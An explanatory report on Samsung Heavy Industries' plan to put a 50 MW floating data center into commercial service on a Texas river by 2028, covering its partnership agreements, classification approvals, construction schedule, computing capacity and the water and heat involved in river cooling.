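# Samsung Heavy Industries' plan for a floating data center by 2028

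## What Samsung Heavy Industries announced in July 2026

A floating data center (FDC) is a data center on a barge or other hull, moored on a river, in a harbor or at sea. Samsung Heavy Industries, the shipbuilder of South Korea's Samsung group, has designed one with a capacity of 50 megawatts (MW) and aims to have it in commercial service by the second quarter of 2028. The *Seoul Economic Daily*, a Korean business newspaper, reported that target at the beginning of July 2026, and technology sites in several countries picked up the story within days. At the time, Samsung Heavy had a design and several partners but no order. Five months later, according to Voltgrid News' *Samsung Heavy Floating Data Center* (2026), it had almost finished the basic design for a first project on a river in Texas, but no tenant had signed a lease and no one had signed a construction contract.

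### What a data center is, and why anyone would float one

A data center is a building full of computers that people use remotely. The computers, or servers, stand in racks, which are metal cabinets a little taller than a person. Transformers and switchgear lower the voltage to what the servers need, batteries and generators provide power when the main supply fails, and fiber-optic cables connect the servers to the outside world. The chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so the cooling plant has to run whenever the servers do.

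The industry measures data centers in megawatts because power limits how many computers a site can run. The usual figure is critical IT capacity, which is the electrical power available to the computers, excluding cooling and losses. A site with 50 MW of critical IT capacity therefore needs a supply of rather more than 50 MW. The July stories gave the size of the barge only as 50 MW. *SHI and M3 sign agreement to build 50 MW floating data center* (2026), an August W.Media article on an engineering contract for the American project, specifies 50 MW of IT capacity per unit. The most likely tenants for such a facility are hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Microsoft that run computing on the largest scale and rent or build whole data centers.

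AI data centers are in demand, but finding places to put them is difficult. Samsung Heavy Industries' June press release, *SHI Expands Global Partnerships for Floating Data Center Business* (2026), cites an estimate by the credit rating agency Moody's that investment in AI data centers of all kinds could reach $3 trillion by 2030. The release also lists power supply, heat and land as the problems that a floating data center should ease. Tom's Hardware added the long queues for grid connections that have stalled projects in the United States and Europe. A year earlier, the chief executive of Kinetics, a unit of the Turkish power-barge company Karpowership, made a similar case to reporters for Bloomberg Government's *Power-Barge Firm Plans Floating Data Centers to Meet AI Demand* (2025), saying that a shipyard can build a floating data center while a developer on land is still waiting for permits.

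Giella (2026), in *Texas may get world's largest floating data center*, lists common complaints against data centers on land, including noise, polluted waterways and higher electricity bills. Texas had a moratorium on environmental permits for data centers that lapsed in November 2026. 김 (2026), in *땅 대신 바다로 가는 AI 데이터센터···K-조선, 해양플랜트 승부수*, reported in November that South Korea's other large shipbuilders, Hanwha Ocean and HD Hyundai, are also looking at the floating data center market because sites and power are hard to get on land. However, the article describes the market as being at an early stage.

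Putting the servers on water makes only cooling easier by itself. A barge that takes its electricity from the shore still needs a grid connection with 50 MW or more to spare, and it still has neighbors on the bank. In *SamsungHeavyIndustries Expands FDC Business* (Lee, 2026), Yoo Jae-seon, an analyst at the Korean broker Hana Securities, expects floating data centers to save time on permits and infrastructure in coastal areas that already have enough power. Elsewhere, much of that advantage is lost unless the barge generates its own electricity.

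### A builder of gas carriers and floating gas plants

Samsung Heavy is a separate company from Samsung Electronics, which makes phones and memory chips, but much of the July coverage blurred the two. GMX's *Samsung planning floating data centre by 2028* attributed the plan to "the tech giant". *Samsung Targets Q2 2028 Launch for Floating Data Center* (Oladimeji, 2026), an item on the data center site Baxtel, appeared under the heading of Samsung SDS, the group's IT services company. It also misidentified two of the partners. It described Capital, a Greek shipowner, as a shipbuilder, and Lloyd's Register, which sets technical rules for ships and checks designs against them, as a financial services firm. The distinction between the Samsung companies matters for judging the plan because Samsung Heavy knows how to put heavy industrial plant on a hull but does not run a cloud business, and it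 relies on partners to test the servers and find a tenant.

Samsung Heavy normally builds large, complicated ships. On December 1, 2026, it announced orders worth 535.4 billion won ($404 million) for a tanker and a carrier of liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled into a liquid, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Heavy wins W535.4b in orders for LNG carrier, tanker* (2026). In earlier years it also built many drillships, which drill for oil in deep water. Its closest product to a floating data center is the floating LNG plant, a hull carrying machinery that turns gas from a field or pipeline into LNG. Samsung Heavy dominates that small market. In early 2025 it had won five of the nine such plants ordered worldwide, according to its own offshore chief in The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Heavy Industries to Deploy Floating LNG Production Facility*. By June 2026 it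 had won seven of eleven newly built plants, including a $2.9 billion contract for a project off Louisiana, according to Han (2026), in *Samsung Heavy Industries wins first U.S. FLNG contract worth $2.9B*.

Samsung Heavy's yards are busy. The company had taken $9.6 billion of new orders by June 10, or 69% of its 2026 target, and its backlog stood at $35.9 billion, as Lee reported. That is more than four years of work at the 2025 rate, when revenue was 10.65 trillion won (about $7.8 billion), according to MarineLink's *Samsung Heavy Industries Books $226M VLGC Pair Order* (2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *Squeezed on land, Samsung wants to put data centres out to sea* (2026), which presented the barges as a use for spare capacity at yards "hungry for new work". A data center barge would have to compete with gas carriers for dock space, so the company presumably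 expects to earn at least as much from it. In the Hana note, Yoo forecasts a higher contract value per vessel and a better margin than on merchant ships, though Hana was recommending the shares at the time.

### Launching, going into service and winning an order

Samsung Heavy had set itself the "goal of commercializing the FDC" (floating data center) by the second quarter of 2028 and was working on "multiple feasible projects" to that end, according to the *Seoul Economic Daily*. This wording, the nearest to the source, comes from the South African technology site Stuff, which quoted it from the shipping newspaper *TradeWinds*. It is more careful than most of the July headlines, which had the company "launching" a data center by 2028. The quoted sentence describes a business goal and names no site or customer, and "multiple feasible projects" suggests that the company had not yet settled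 on one project.

TechRadar's *Samsung says it will launch a floating data center by 2028* shows how the wording changed. The headline uses "launch", while the text describes plans to "commercialize" floating data centers as soon as the second quarter of 2028 and to secure orders before any installation. Oladimeji wrote that the orders would arrive "by the launch date", which would allow the first order to come as late as the launch day itself. DoNews' *三星重工业计划2028年下半年商用首艘浮动数据中心* (2026) put commercial service in the second half of 2028, but it carries a notice that an AI model generated it, and the other reports agree on the second quarter.

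A vessel's order, launch and entry into commercial service can be years apart. An order is a contract under which a customer pays for a vessel, and a launch is the day the hull first floats. Commercial service begins after the yard has fitted and tested the equipment, the vessel has reached its mooring, and a paying tenant has started using it. Financial News (2026) reported that Samsung Heavy launched the hull of Cedar LNG, a floating gas plant for the coast of British Columbia, in June 2026. The company expects to deliver it in the first half of 2028, after installing modules of 2,000 to 7,000 tons and finishing the tanks and the testing. The time from launch to delivery is about as long as the time between the July report and the FDC's target date. A data center barge should be simpler to fit out than a gas plant, but one launched in the spring of 2028 would still be very unlikely to have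 a tenant using it by June.

The order therefore has to come early. On July 13, Kim (2026) reported in *SamsungHeavyIndustries Expected to Be Re-evaluated as FDC Project Gains Momentum* that the broker SK Securities thought the company would probably sign a contract soon, because it had set its first commercial service for the second quarter of 2028. It had still not signed one by December 1, when Edaily's *"물 위 데이터센터 띄운다"…오픈AI·앤스로픽 만난 삼성중공업* (2026) described the American project as an order that Samsung Heavy hoped to win. Fewer than nineteen months then remained before the end of that quarter. By comparison, MarineLink reported that Samsung Heavy's September 2026 contract for two gas carriers runs to February 2030, forty-one months after signing. Much of such a period can be spent waiting for a place in the dock. SK Securities expected the FDC to go into Dock 2, which it called the most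 efficient choice, and the 2028 date depends on the company giving the barge an early place there.

In July, TechRadar, GMX, Stuff and The Next Web reported the 2028 target alongside a quotation from Sung-an Choi, the chief executive, who called floating data centers "a major new opportunity for the shipbuilding and offshore industries." The quotation comes from a release Samsung Heavy issued on June 3, a month before the news about 2028, when the company was signing cooperation agreements at a shipping exhibition in Athens. A reader could easily take it for a comment on the schedule, but the release contains no date for commercial service.

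### The July design

Samsung Heavy intends to build a new barge for the data center, while some rivals are fitting servers into existing ships, as Mitsui OSK Lines and Hitachi are doing in Japan. The Next Web reported that the barge would hold a server hall, its own power generation and LNG tanks. *Samsung will schwimmendes Rechenzentrum bauen* (Halmenschlager, 2026) has the fullest retelling of the Korean newspaper's account, which distinguishes two models. A nearshore FDC lies close to the coast and takes electricity from land, while an offshore FDC lies far out and generates its own. Samsung Heavy plans to start with the nearshore model and finish it within two years.

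By TechRadar's account in July, the first units would run mainly on shore power. This is a change of emphasis from the spring, when the American Bureau of Shipping, a body like Lloyd's Register, gave the 50 MW design a first, general approval. ABS (2026) reported the company's view that the on-board power system would minimize reliance on onshore electricity. Both statements could be true of the same design, which Tom's Hardware described in June as able to draw power through subsea cables in ports and coastal waters or generate its own from LNG in fuel cells. The difference matters to customers because a barge with its own power plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it needs a fuel supply and much more machinery. A barge that uses shore power is easier to build but has to be located where the grid has spare capacity. The July accounts leave open whether the generators on the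 first barge would run all the time or only during a power cut.

Samsung Heavy defines a floating data center (FDC) as one on a river or an ocean, and Giella reports that the first units are to go into a river in Texas. Some coverage gave a misleading picture of the setting. The Next Web used the phrase "out to sea", and Stuff imagined a data center in the ocean. At a sheltered freshwater mooring, the designers would have less salt and far fewer waves to deal with.

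### How much computing 50 MW buys

Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a common rack for AI work in 2026, holds 72 AI chips and draws up to about 140 kilowatts. If a tenth of the barge's 50 MW goes to network switches, storage and ordinary servers, the remaining 45 MW would run about 320 of these racks, with about 23,000 chips. Racks of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, draw about 200 kilowatts each. On the same assumption, the barge would run about 225 of them, with about 16,000 considerably faster chips.

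NDTV's *Samsung Plans Floating AI Data Centres On Ships To Meet Growing Demand* put the capacity at "tens of thousands of AI servers". That is about right for the number of chips if they are built into GB300 racks, but too high for the number of servers. Each server in a GB300 rack has four chips, so the barge would have fewer than 6,000 servers.

The barge's 50 MW is small beside the largest sites on land. Crusoe, the developer of the campus that OpenAI uses at Abilene, Texas, planned it for about 1.2 gigawatts in eight buildings, or 150 MW a building. That figure includes cooling and losses. Adding a fifth to the barge's capacity to account for these brings it to 60 MW, which is less than half of one Abilene building, and matching the campus would take about twenty barges. A company that wants to train the largest new models would need a larger site, but 50 MW is plenty for running finished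 models. The Texas project could comprise two units, according to Slashdot's *Samsung Heavy Aims For World's First Large Floating Data Center* (2026). Samsung Heavy has also drawn up a 200 MW version, which ABS (2026) approved in principle in August. Even a single 50 MW barge would be large for a data center on or under the water, since the underwater one that the Chinese company HiCloud helped to develop has a capacity of 24 MW.

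## The agreements and approvals behind the plan

By December 2026, Samsung Heavy had signed at least nine agreements on floating data centers and obtained three approvals from classification societies, the bodies that set technical rules for ships. Only one of the nine, a July engineering contract with the Dallas developer Mousterian, is for work on a specific project, and it covers design, not construction. Most of the others are memorandums of understanding (MOUs), in which companies state that they intend to work together, usually without committing to buy or build anything. The companies announced the main agreements in press releases that summarize the terms but leave out most of the key details, such as payments, deadlines and exclusivity.

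### The letter of intent with OpenAI

The first agreement was a letter of intent, which OpenAI and four Samsung companies announced on October 1, 2025. Like an MOU, a letter of intent records plans and is usually not binding. Floating data centers were a small part of the agreement. The group's announcement, Samsung (2025), begins with memory chips, for which OpenAI projected demand of up to 900,000 silicon wafers a month. Samsung Heavy and the construction company Samsung C&T also agreed to work with OpenAI on the "joint development of floating data centers" and to explore floating power plants and control centers. The companies gave no size, site, date or price, and they acknowledged that technical complexity had so far kept such facilities rare.

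The announcement does not mention a lease, although Tom's Hardware took the letter to mean that Samsung Heavy had a "potential anchor tenant", a large customer whose lease makes the rest of a project possible. OpenAI could help develop floating data centers without renting one, and it had an obvious reason to sign anyway, since it wanted the memory chips. Fourteen months later, OpenAI was one of four technology companies that Samsung Heavy was consulting about their requirements, so the letter had apparently not led to a commitment. Samsung C&T has no role in any of the 2026 agreements described below.

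### The April approvals and MOUs

Samsung Heavy presented its barge at Data Center World, a trade conference held in Washington from April 20 to 23, 2026. During the conference it received two approvals in principle (AIPs) for the 50 MW design, one from the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) and one from Lloyd's Register, according to Samsung Heavy Industries' *SHI Seeks Entry into the U.S. Market with Floating Data Centers* (2026). An AIP means that a classification society has found no obvious reason the concept couldn't meet its rules. It does not approve a detailed design or oblige anyone to build the vessel. ABS published its own notice of the approval on May 14, so the coverage gives two dates for the same AIP.

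Samsung Heavy also signed two MOUs at the conference, one of them with ABB, the electrical engineering company. The English release names ABB correctly at the top but misprints it as "ABS" in the text. This makes it look as though ABS, the classification society checking the barges, had agreed to help develop them.

The other MOU was with Mousterian, which also calls itself M3. Mousterian (2026) set out the division of work a few days later. Mousterian is to find the sites and tenants and lead each project's development and delivery, while Samsung Heavy is to engineer and build the barges. Min Suh, Mousterian's chief executive, spoke of "gigawatt-scale delivery", which would take twenty 50 MW barges, but the release does not commit Mousterian to ordering any. It closes with the usual warning that actual results may differ materially from the plans.

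### Mousterian and its founders

Under this arrangement, Samsung Heavy's first sale depends on Mousterian, a company the public had not heard of before April 2026. Suh founded it with Chase Ott-Wick, its chief design and technical officer. Ott-Wick previously worked on a floating data center at the American company Nautilus Data Technologies, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas Startup Mousterian Inks Deal for Its First U.S. Floating Data Center*. Mousterian says its leaders include "the team behind the world's first operational floating data center", but Dallas Innovates calls the Nautilus facility a prototype and names only Ott-Wick as having worked on it.

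Few people have run servers on a barge, so the experience of Mousterian's founders has some value to Samsung Heavy, but it was on a much smaller scale. Tom's Hardware puts the capacity of the Nautilus barge in Stockton, California, at 6.5 MW, and one Samsung Heavy barge would have nearly eight times that. Mousterian must also persuade a hyperscaler to sign a lease, secure a large supply of power and raise money for the project. The founders' work on barges is less of a guide to how well they will do those tasks.

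Mousterian's plans for a site have been less settled than its partnership. Miller (2026), who saw Samsung Heavy's models at the Washington conference, reported in May that the first project would put several vessels in the Houston area. Dallas Innovates reported that Mousterian was developing a Houston site, partly on land and partly on water, beside a gas-fired power plant. By late November, Samsung Heavy was describing the location as an inland river in Texas but had not named the river.

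### The June agreements

Samsung Heavy added three agreements in the first days of June. On June 1, in Taipei, it signed a joint development agreement with Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers. Under it, Supermicro is to test whether its servers run reliably on rivers and at sea, and Samsung Heavy is to develop ways to keep the barge in position and protect the equipment from salt and humidity. Samsung Heavy's announcement includes no server order and no date for the results.

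The next day, in Athens, Samsung Heavy signed an MOU with Lloyd's Register and the Greek shipowner Capital. Samsung Heavy is to develop and build the barges, Capital is to look for projects and investment, and Lloyd's Register is to work on the rules that would apply. A shipowner could be a useful partner because Samsung Heavy may need someone to buy its barges and rent them out for years, as shipowners already do with other expensive vessels. But Capital has not promised any money. Its chief executive, Jerry Kalogiratos, described the agreement as part of a commitment to "exploring new opportunities".

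Capital and Mousterian are both supposed to find projects, so Samsung Heavy was evidently not relying on Texas alone. That fits its statement in July that it was working on "multiple feasible projects", but it has announced an engineering contract only for Mousterian's project.

According to Capital Clean Energy Carriers (2026), the Capital company that signed the MOU, Lloyd's Register had confirmed that the original design was feasible, including its structure, its safety and the integration of its on-board power plant. That design used seawater for cooling. The Texas barge would sit in a river and draw its power from land, so some of the assessment would not apply to it, and its connections to the shore would matter more than in the original design.

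The third agreement was an MOU with LR Advisory, the consulting arm of Lloyd's Register, which is to study the North American market and help work out the business case. The work includes feasibility studies and techno-economic modeling to calculate whether a given design would pay for itself. So a month before the news of its 2028 target, Samsung Heavy was still arranging studies of whether its barges made commercial sense.

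### The engineering contract

Samsung Heavy and Mousterian signed their engineering contract on July 22 and announced it in August. In their release, carried in Pipeline's *M3, Samsung to Partner on First US Floating Data Center* (2026), they call it the first definitive project agreement under the April MOU. The contract covers barges with 50 MW of critical IT capacity each, for Texas and "other key U.S. markets".

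The two companies are to carry out three stages of design together. Basic design sets the vessel's size, layout and main systems. Detailed engineering then works out the structure, piping, wiring and equipment in enough detail for suppliers to quote prices and a classification society to check the result. In production design, the yard turns this into the drawings and instructions its workers use to cut steel and assemble the hull in blocks. A yard can start building before all these drawings are ready, but it cannot do much until detailed engineering is well advanced.

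None of this obliges Mousterian to buy a barge. That would require an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract, under which a builder commits to deliver a finished facility, normally for an agreed price and by an agreed date. The parties intend to sign one "upon or prior to completion of the engineering works". Signing before the engineering is finished would save time, since the yard could reserve a dock and order equipment with long delivery times, such as transformers. But Samsung Heavy would have to commit to a price before it knew exactly what it had to build, and it has never built this type of vessel.

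Giella described the July agreement as a deal "to build" a floating data center, which overstates the commitment. If no tenant appears, the two companies could finish the drawings and stop there. The contract is still better evidence of serious intent than the MOUs, because engineers at both companies have to spend months on it. The release does not disclose what the work costs or which company pays for it.

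### The August agreement with ABS

On August 4, ABS and Samsung Heavy announced a design approval agreement, under which ABS will review the 50 MW barge against its own rules and the regulations of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping. They also announced an approval in principle (AIP) for a 200 MW version. The announcement was one of several that followed the July 23 opening of the Korea-U.S. Shipbuilding Partnership Center in Washington. According to Offshore's *ABS and Samsung Heavy Industries advance floating data center concepts*, the South Korean trade ministry and the US Department of Commerce set up the center together.

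ABS had agreed to begin a review that could lead to approval of the 50 MW barge. Giella mistakenly reported that ABS had "approved designs" for it in August, an understandable error given the name of the agreement. Samsung Heavy had not quite finished the basic design for the Texas barge by the end of November, so ABS cannot have approved the complete design before then.

TechSpot's *Samsung is building floating data centers on ships, and it's already got* (2026) reported "regulatory approval" in its June headline, when Samsung Heavy had only the April AIPs. Classification societies are not regulators, although governments often rely on their work. A project in Texas would still need permits from public authorities.

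The design under review may not be the one intended for Texas. The August agreement concerns Samsung Heavy's own 50 MW barge, which received its AIP as a vessel that generates its own power, while the July contract is for barges that Samsung Heavy is designing with Mousterian. When the companies announced that contract in August, they said only that they expected ABS to act as the project's classification society. The two designs probably have much in common, but any changes made for a river site with power from land would also need checking.

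### From approval in principle to a vessel in service

ABS has a special procedure for vessels that its existing rules do not fully cover. Under ABS's *New Technology Qualification Cutsheet*, a vessel counts as a novel concept if new technology appreciably changes its purpose, capabilities or risks. One of the categories is for existing designs in new applications, so the technology itself does not have to be new. A data center barge seems to fit this category, since barges and server halls are both familiar and only the combination is unusual.

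The procedure starts with the AIP, which ABS grants early to help the designer show partners and regulators that a project is feasible, as World Nuclear News' *Korean designed nuclear-powered LNG carrier certified* explains. The approval is conditional, and ABS's *AIP Novel Concept Cutsheet* describes an "Approval Road Map" that lists the further work and documents the designer must complete to obtain final approval. ABS and Samsung Heavy have not said what the road map for the 50 MW barge contains.

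Design review comes next, and the August agreement provides for it. The designer submits drawings and calculations for areas such as hull strength, stability, fire protection, electrical systems and moorings. The society's engineers check these against the rules and send back comments, and the designer revises the drawings until the society accepts them. The engineers may also need risk studies for a novel vessel, because existing rules don't cover some hazards. On a data center barge, these hazards might include a fire in a large battery bank below deck or a coolant leak into a hall full of live electrical equipment.

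During construction, the society's surveyors visit the yard to check that the steel, welds and machinery match the approved drawings, and to attend the tests. In *Offshore Data Centers*, ABS offers to class the whole floating facility, including the system that holds it in place, and to certify components such as cooling units and power modules separately. If the finished vessel passes, it receives its class certificate, which insurers and lenders usually want to see. Surveyors then return at regular intervals for as long as the vessel remains in class. Under ABS's *Guidance Notes on Review and Approval of Novel Concepts* (2003), the findings of the earlier risk studies inform the inspections at the yard and in service.

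Class certification concerns the safety of the vessel and its equipment. Even if ABS approved every drawing, Samsung Heavy and Mousterian would still have to meet a tenant's other demands, such as how many minutes a year the servers may be without power, who may enter the server hall, and how many separate fiber-optic routes connect it to the shore.

The 50 MW barge was therefore at the second of these stages in December 2026, and the 200 MW version was at the first. An AIP alone is weak evidence that a yard will build a design. ABS (2025) gave one to Samsung Heavy's design for a floating nuclear power plant with two small reactors and has also given one to a nuclear-powered LNG carrier. Neither was close to delivery a year later. The Singaporean yard group Seatrium also has a 30 MW reference design for a floating data center and is developing a 100 MW concept, according to Bureau Veritas'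 *Seatrium's Floating Data Center*.

### The fuel-cell MOU

Samsung Heavy has also signed an MOU with the Japanese company Morimura on solid oxide fuel cells for ships and floating data centers. The cells make electricity from a fuel such as natural gas through a high-temperature chemical reaction, without burning it. Voltgrid News's December article mentions the MOU but gives no date or terms. It reports that Samsung Heavy regards fuel cells and small nuclear reactors as long-term options for barges that generate their own power. The Texas barges are to connect to the local grid, so the first project does not appear to depend on Morimura.

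### The order in December 2026

Kim Kyung-hee, head of Samsung Heavy's Future Business Division, gave the company's latest account of the Texas project in an interview Bloomberg published on November 30. Kim expected to win the order and said the basic design was nearly complete, according to Voltgrid News, which drew on the *Japan Times* version of the interview. The project could consist of two 50 MW units, and the potential tenant was a major US hyperscaler that Kim did not name.

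If work began when the engineering contract was signed, basic design took about four months. The two later stages involve many more drawings, but the yard can overlap them with each other and with the start of construction.

Samsung Heavy will get its final contract only after Mousterian, the facility's planned operator, has signed a tenant, according to Voltgrid News. Giella reported on December 2 that the shipbuilder was still waiting. This sequence is normal for data centers, because a developer without much money of its own borrows against the rent that a large, creditworthy tenant has promised to pay, and it can rarely pay a builder until it has the lease. But before a hyperscaler commits, it will want to know where the barge will be, when it will arrive and who will supply the power. Mousterian has to make firm promises on all three while the project still lacks site approvals, a grid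 connection and a construction contract.

Samsung Heavy has also been meeting OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google, but reports differ on what the meetings were about. Voltgrid News, citing Edaily, wrote that Samsung Heavy wanted to learn the companies' requirements. Giella, citing the Bloomberg interview, wrote that the companies were in talks about becoming tenants. The first version is more plausible for Nvidia, because its main business is selling chips and its specifications largely determine how much power and cooling each rack needs. With the others, a discussion of requirements could turn into a negotiation over a lease. Google would fit Kim's description of the potential tenant, but so would Microsoft, Amazon or Meta. In both accounts, none of the four had signed a lease.

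Samsung Heavy has given no date for the order. It claims it can deliver a barge in as little as 12 months. At that pace, it would need a construction contract by about June 2027 to have the barge ready by the end of June 2028. The contract would have to come earlier to allow time for the voyage from South Korea, the mooring and the installation of the tenant's servers.

| Agreement or approval | Date | Position in early December 2026 |
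|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent with OpenAI | October 1, 2025 | Signed; joint development, no lease |
| AIPs for the 50 MW design from ABS and Lloyd's Register | April 2026 | Granted; concept only |
| MOUs with Mousterian and ABB | April 2026 | Signed; no order |
| Joint development agreement with Supermicro | June 1, 2026 | Signed; testing and research |
| MOUs with Capital and Lloyd's Register, and with LR Advisory | June 2026 | Signed; no investment promised |
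| Engineering contract with Mousterian | July 22, 2026 | Signed; basic design nearly complete |
| Agreement for ABS to review the 50 MW design | Announced August 4, 2026 | Signed; no design approval announced |
| AIP for the 200 MW design from ABS | Announced August 4, 2026 | Granted; concept only |
| MOU with Morimura on fuel cells | Date not reported | Signed; terms not reported |
| Tenant's lease | None | Not signed |
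| EPC contract | None | Not signed |

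## Cooling the servers with river or sea water

Computers that draw 50 MW of electricity give off 50 MW of heat, as much as 25,000 household space heaters. Most data centers on land release their heat into the air, but a floating one can release it into the surrounding water. According to the Bloomberg article quoted on Slashdot, cheaper cooling is the main advantage of putting a data center on water. The saving is real but smaller when compared with the best new data centers on land, and it depends on the river being able to absorb the heat in a dry Texas summer.

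### From the chip to the river

The next generation of AI chips should each give off about 2,000 watts of heat, according to UC Davis, where engineers have designed a shipping-container data center for them. Fans cannot blow enough air over such a small surface to keep it cool. Instead, pumps push liquid through a cold plate, a metal block with narrow channels inside that sits directly on the chip. The liquid is usually purified water, sometimes mixed with glycol. A rack drawing 140 kilowatts needs a little over 3 liters a second if the liquid warms by 10°C on the way through.

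*Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) describes cold plates as the industry standard for dense AI racks. Air still cools the lower-power components, so a server hall with cold plates also needs some air conditioning.

Heat leaves the racks through a chain of loops, which *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) traces for several types of data center. Liquid from the cold plates circulates in a closed loop and passes its heat to a second closed loop that serves the whole facility. This happens in a heat exchanger, where the two liquids flow on opposite sides of thin metal walls, so heat crosses but the liquids never mix. On land, the second loop often leads to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, and then to a cooling tower that evaporates water into the air. On a barge, the loop can instead lead to another heat exchanger with river water on the other side.

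Samsung Heavy has not published its cooling layout, but Nautilus, the company behind the Stockton barge, has described this kind of system. River water enters through an intake several feet below the barge and passes through a filter to the heat exchanger, according to Data Center Frontier's *Nautilus Expands With Floating Data Centers in Two New Markets*. The water spends about a minute on board and returns to the river less than 4°F (2.2°C) warmer, according to the trade publication DatacenterDynamics. The closed freshwater loop protects the servers, because silt and algae from a river would soon block the channels in a cold plate.

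### How much electricity this saves

The usual measure of a data center's efficiency is its power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total power divided by the power its computers use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. With 50 MW of computers, a PUE of 1.3 means a total of 65 MW, and 1.15 means 57.5 MW. The difference of 7.5 MW is about 65,700 megawatt-hours a year at full load.

Where the grid connection limits a data center's size, a developer may value efficient cooling more for the extra computers it allows than for the lower electricity bill. A 65 MW connection supports 50 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.3 but 56.5 MW at 1.15. The extra 6.5 MW would run about 40 more Nvidia GB300 racks, with a tenth of the power set aside for network equipment and storage.

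A PUE of 1.15 is a reasonable expectation for a barge. *Pathways to a Low Carbon Future Floating Nuclear Power Data Center*, a concept study by ABS, uses the Nautilus cooling system and rates it at 1.15 or less. That system cools the servers with air and needs compressors, so a barge that removes most of its heat through cold plates should have a somewhat lower PUE.

According to Voltgrid News, Cho Jin-kyun, a professor at Hanbat National University in South Korea, told Bloomberg he estimated that optimized cooling could cut a data center's cooling power by more than half and its total power by about 10%. The two figures are consistent if cooling takes about a fifth of the total. In a 65 MW facility, that is 13 MW. Halving it saves 6.5 MW, or 10% of the total, and lowers the PUE from 1.3 to 1.17.

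Cho's estimate thus implies a fairly modern data center as the starting point. *Computing at Sea* (Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar, 2026) puts cooling at 15 to 25% of the power used by large modern sites on land and 35 to 40% at older ones. It gives a worldwide average PUE of 1.58 for 2023, and almost any new barge would compare well with that. But it also gives an average of 1.09 for Google's data centers in 2025. Floating platforms in commercial operation have achieved 1.11 to 1.15. The paper presents this as an improvement on the best land sites, although it is slightly worse than the paper's own figure for Google.

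New AI data centers on land are also adopting cold plates. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated cooling systems in 57 cities and found that liquid cooling uses 25 to 56% less cooling energy than air cooling. That is roughly the saving Cho described, without the need for a river. They calculated that a land site could reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08 if its coolant can be warm enough that the site never needs chillers. With 50 MW of computers, such a site would use about 54 MW in total, 3.5 MW less than a barge with a PUE of 1.15.

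River cooling has a clearer advantage over land sites that try to save water in a hot climate. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water supplies, compares two facilities that the same company operates in Nevada. The one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has a PUE 6.4 to 10.2% higher than the one that relies on it. A barge could avoid evaporating water on board without that increase in PUE, because river water carries heat away much better than dry air does.

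PUE can also make a facility that runs warm look more efficient than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that servers use more power when their coolant is warmer. Because PUE counts that power as computing, it can fall while the electricity bill rises. A tenant comparing a barge with a land site would need each one's total electricity use for the same work, as well as its PUE.

### How much water 50 MW needs

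The amount of water the barge needs depends on how much it warms the water before returning it:

flow = heat / (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

A cubic meter of fresh water weighs about 1,000 kilograms, and each kilogram absorbs 4,186 joules for every degree it warms. A cubic meter that warms by 2.2°C carries away 9.2 million joules. At 50 MW, the computers produce 50 million joules of heat every second, so they need 5.4 cubic meters of water a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in under eight minutes. If the water warms by 5°C, they need 2.4 cubic meters a second. The flows for seawater are within about 2% of these.

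The pumps, transformers and other equipment also produce heat, but not all of the barge's heat goes into the water. Chin and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data center passes 85 to 90 MW to its cooling system. At that rate, a barge drawing 57.5 MW would put about 49 to 52 MW into the river, so 50 MW is a reasonable estimate.

| Temperature rise | Flow for one 50 MW unit | Flow for two units | Two units' share of a river flowing at 20 m³/s |
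|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2°C | 5.4 m³/s | 10.9 m³/s | 54% |
| 5°C | 2.4 m³/s | 4.8 m³/s | 24% |
| 10°C | 1.2 m³/s | 2.4 m³/s | 12% |

According to ABS, a temperature rise of about 10°C is typical in open water, while inland and coastal sites may have to limit it to as little as 2°C, so the Texas barges would probably belong near the top of the table. Moving 5.4 cubic meters of water a second would take little power, about 0.7 MW if the pumps are 75% efficient and the filters, pipes and heat exchangers resist the flow as much as a 10-meter climb would.

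Finding a river with that much water to spare is harder. The Texas river is still unnamed, so I use the lower Brazos, which passes southwest of Houston, as a stand-in. It carries very roughly 200 cubic meters a second averaged over the year but can drop to about 20 in a dry summer. At the average flow, two barges that warm their cooling water by 2.2°C would take in about 5% of the river and, once the returned water had fully mixed, warm the whole river by about 0.1°C. At the dry-summer flow, they would take in more than half of the river and warm all of it by about 1.2°C.

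Letting the cooling water warm up more would reduce the intake but not the heat. The same 100 MW would go into a smaller, hotter stream, and the river would end up just as warm after mixing. Reducing that warming would require fewer computers, a bigger river or another outlet for the heat.

Samsung Heavy's preference for sheltered water makes it harder to choose a site. According to Slashdot's excerpt, the company is designing the barges for rivers and areas behind breakwaters, and it prefers inland waterways in Texas because they reduce the risk from hurricanes. But sheltered water often moves slowly, and ABS notes that the heat has to be released where there is enough current to carry it away. In a dead-end channel or behind a breakwater, warm water from the outlet could drift back to the intake and make the cooling less effective.

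### No potable water and "zero process discharge"

In its August release, carried in Pipeline, Mousterian promises "bulk non-evaporative cooling" that uses no potable water and has "zero process discharge" to the waterway. Journalists broadened the claim when they repeated it. Voltgrid News reported no discharge into the surrounding water, and Giella's article reported no discharge of substances.

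None of these versions mentions where the heat goes. Masanet lists the possible destinations for a data center's heat as the outdoor air, surface water, the ground and a nearby user, such as a building that needs heating. The release rules out evaporation and says the design eliminates air-cooled chillers and their fans. It mentions no customer for the heat, and a barge could not easily put 50 MW into the ground. That leaves the river, which would also fit the concept that Samsung Heavy presented with Lloyd's Register in June. That concept used seawater for cooling, according to w.media's *Samsung to develop floating data centers with international partners*.

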